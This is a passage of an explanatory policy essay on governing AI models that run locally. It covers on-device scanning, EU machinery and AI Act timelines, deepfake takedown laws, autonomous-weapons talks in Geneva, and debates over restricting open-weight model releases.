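A scanner can also keep its result on the phone. Apple's Communication Safety feature blurs nude pictures on children's devices without notifying Apple, and the filters on Gemini Nano block requests without keeping a record. This approach preserves most of the user's privacy and can protect a child or discourage an impulsive user, but it doesn't help police find offenders.

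A scanner that reports to a company or the police restores more of the control a host has, and so gives up the main benefit of running a model locally. Everyone who keeps the phone's standard software would lose that benefit, while a careful offender could use a computer without the scanner. Supporters can fairly answer that many offenders are careless, but the people who most need confidentiality, such as lawyers and activists, can't tell from the outside what a scanner will look for next year. In November 2025, EU governments dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position on a proposed child-protection law.

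### Robot makers

Some robot makers lock speed and force limits into the controller and also limit where the machine can go. A maker can withdraw a location limit as easily as it added it. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese drone maker DJI stopped blocking US flights in restricted zones and began showing warnings instead.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots sold for practical work. Makers will have to assess hazards and protect safety-related software from accidental or deliberate corruption. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Robots will therefore be subject to the new general rules for about a year and a half before the AI-specific ones apply.

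The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until specific standards exist, and advises them to base risk assessments on the current state of science and technology. The AI requirements concern systems with a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety. The European Union also counts a part as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A model that steers a strong robot arm could count as one, unless a separate controller keeps the arm safe whatever the model does. But the strict requirements apply only if the machine also needs an outside assessment, and many machines don't.

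A business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's duties, but a private person who modifies a robot for their own use does not, so the regulation leaves hobbyists free to install a downloaded model. Stricter locks would mostly hurt researchers, who buy many of today's humanoids to program them. Anyone could still build a robot arm from parts.

| Date | EU rules that start to apply |
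|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make abuse imagery; marking of AI output by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
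| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements for machinery, at the latest |

### Platforms and the user's conduct

A picture made in private often becomes visible when someone shares it. Social media companies can then remove it, close the account and report a crime, whichever model made it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Companies rushing to meet that deadline may delete lawful pictures, and they can't see pictures shared in end-to-end encrypted chats.

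The EU requires AI generators to add a machine-readable mark to their output, which should help platforms recognise it. However, people who run models locally can switch off the marking or remove it afterwards. Sokhansanj notes that AI tools can strip even watermarks designed to survive editing, and proposes voluntary labelling by journalists and other professionals instead. Such a label can support a claim that a picture is genuine, but the lack of one doesn't show whether the picture is genuine or fake.

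The last control point is the law on what people do with a model. Fraud, hacking and making child abuse imagery are crimes whether the model runs on a server or a phone. Enforcing these laws burdens lawful users the least because it doesn't restrict their tools. But enforcement usually comes after the harm, and only if someone notices it.

Private use is harder to regulate. The EU bans cover people who use a system to make the forbidden material, but the AI Act generally exempts personal, non-professional use, so police would have to rely on national criminal law. In February 2025, a federal judge in the Wisconsin case described earlier dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects such possession. The charges of producing and distributing the images stood, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

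### Rules for autonomous weapons

None of these civilian controls applies to an army that runs image recognition on its own drones. The AI Act, for instance, exempts military uses. The remaining option is international law, where progress is slow because the UN's conventional weapons conference in Geneva decides by consensus.

At the UN arms conference in Geneva in November 2026, member states agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. But the 128 members could not agree to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states favour a treaty.

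Onboard models would make a treaty hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that follows a target marked by a pilot may look exactly like one that chooses its own. Both need a camera and a small computer, and the network that recognises vehicles can be a file of a few megabytes. An army could also install different software soon after passing an inspection. Without a radio link to a server, there is no outside traffic to monitor.

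Governments could require drones to keep tamper-resistant records of who selected each target. These records would help an army investigate its own conduct, but few armies would show them to an enemy, and many drones are destroyed in the attack. A treaty might therefore have to rely mainly on rules of use, backed by evidence from the battlefield. Such a treaty could still be useful. The same UN convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without an inspection system, and armies have largely complied with the ban. But those lasers offered much less military advantage than drones that still work under jamming.

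### How far to restrict open weights

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. It based this advice on marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond that from closed models, other technology and weights already published. If a search engine gives the same help as a model, restricting the model does little to reduce risk.

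The agency acknowledged a serious problem with waiting: the evidence for a restriction may appear only after the dangerous model is public. Hosted models partly solve this, because they are several months ahead and testers can study their capabilities before open-weight models catch up. The method is less suited to the small models that run on phones, because the agency was studying large "dual-use foundation models". It did not count a risk as marginal, meaning added by those large models, if models with fewer than 10 billion parameters posed it equally.

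US policy then moved further towards openness. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the study. A rule issued that month would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed weights while exempting published ones, but the government withdrew it in May. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open weights. Some of the monitoring has continued through the government's testing centre, CAISI, which has examined strong Chinese open-weight models.

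Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want more caution. Under their proposed tiers, most models would stay open, but developers would have to show that more capable ones are safe enough before publishing them. Only vetted researchers would have access to the riskiest models, either by getting the weights, as with some medical databases, or by working in a closed environment without downloading them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they add that society should also guard the places where harm would occur, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

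Vetted access can fail quickly. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. Restraint by one company also achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. The closed environment protects well against leaks, but competition is harder to address without an international standard. Even so, a delay of a few months gives defenders time to fix software. Tests for a tier should also account for later compression, because a model that needs a server at release may run on a phone within a year.

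Sokhansanj instead starts with the people who already run models at home. The proposals include optional safety layers, voluntary labels and a safe harbour, which protects developers from legal liability if they take agreed precautions. Most users aren't criminals, so these measures could reduce accidents even though criminals won't adopt them. They could also give honest developers a reason to add safeguards. The measures would complement criminal law but could not replace a decision to withhold a truly dangerous model.

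The case for openness is strongest for research. Many of the safeguard experiments described earlier required access to weights, and a company that grants access can withdraw it from a critic. Open weights also let small companies and public bodies build products without depending on a competitor. Solaiman and colleagues warn that hardware costs keep many of these organizations from using the largest models, so models that run on a phone spread this benefit much more widely.

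Privacy is a weaker argument, because closed models on phones offer it too. Their users do, however, have to trust the maker's updates and can't easily check what the software records. Opponents reply that none of these benefits can outweigh a catastrophe, because nobody can take a release back. That is a good reason to hold back a model that tests show would greatly help someone build a biological weapon, but not to restrict an eight-billion-parameter chatbot whose abilities are already available in hundreds of other downloads.
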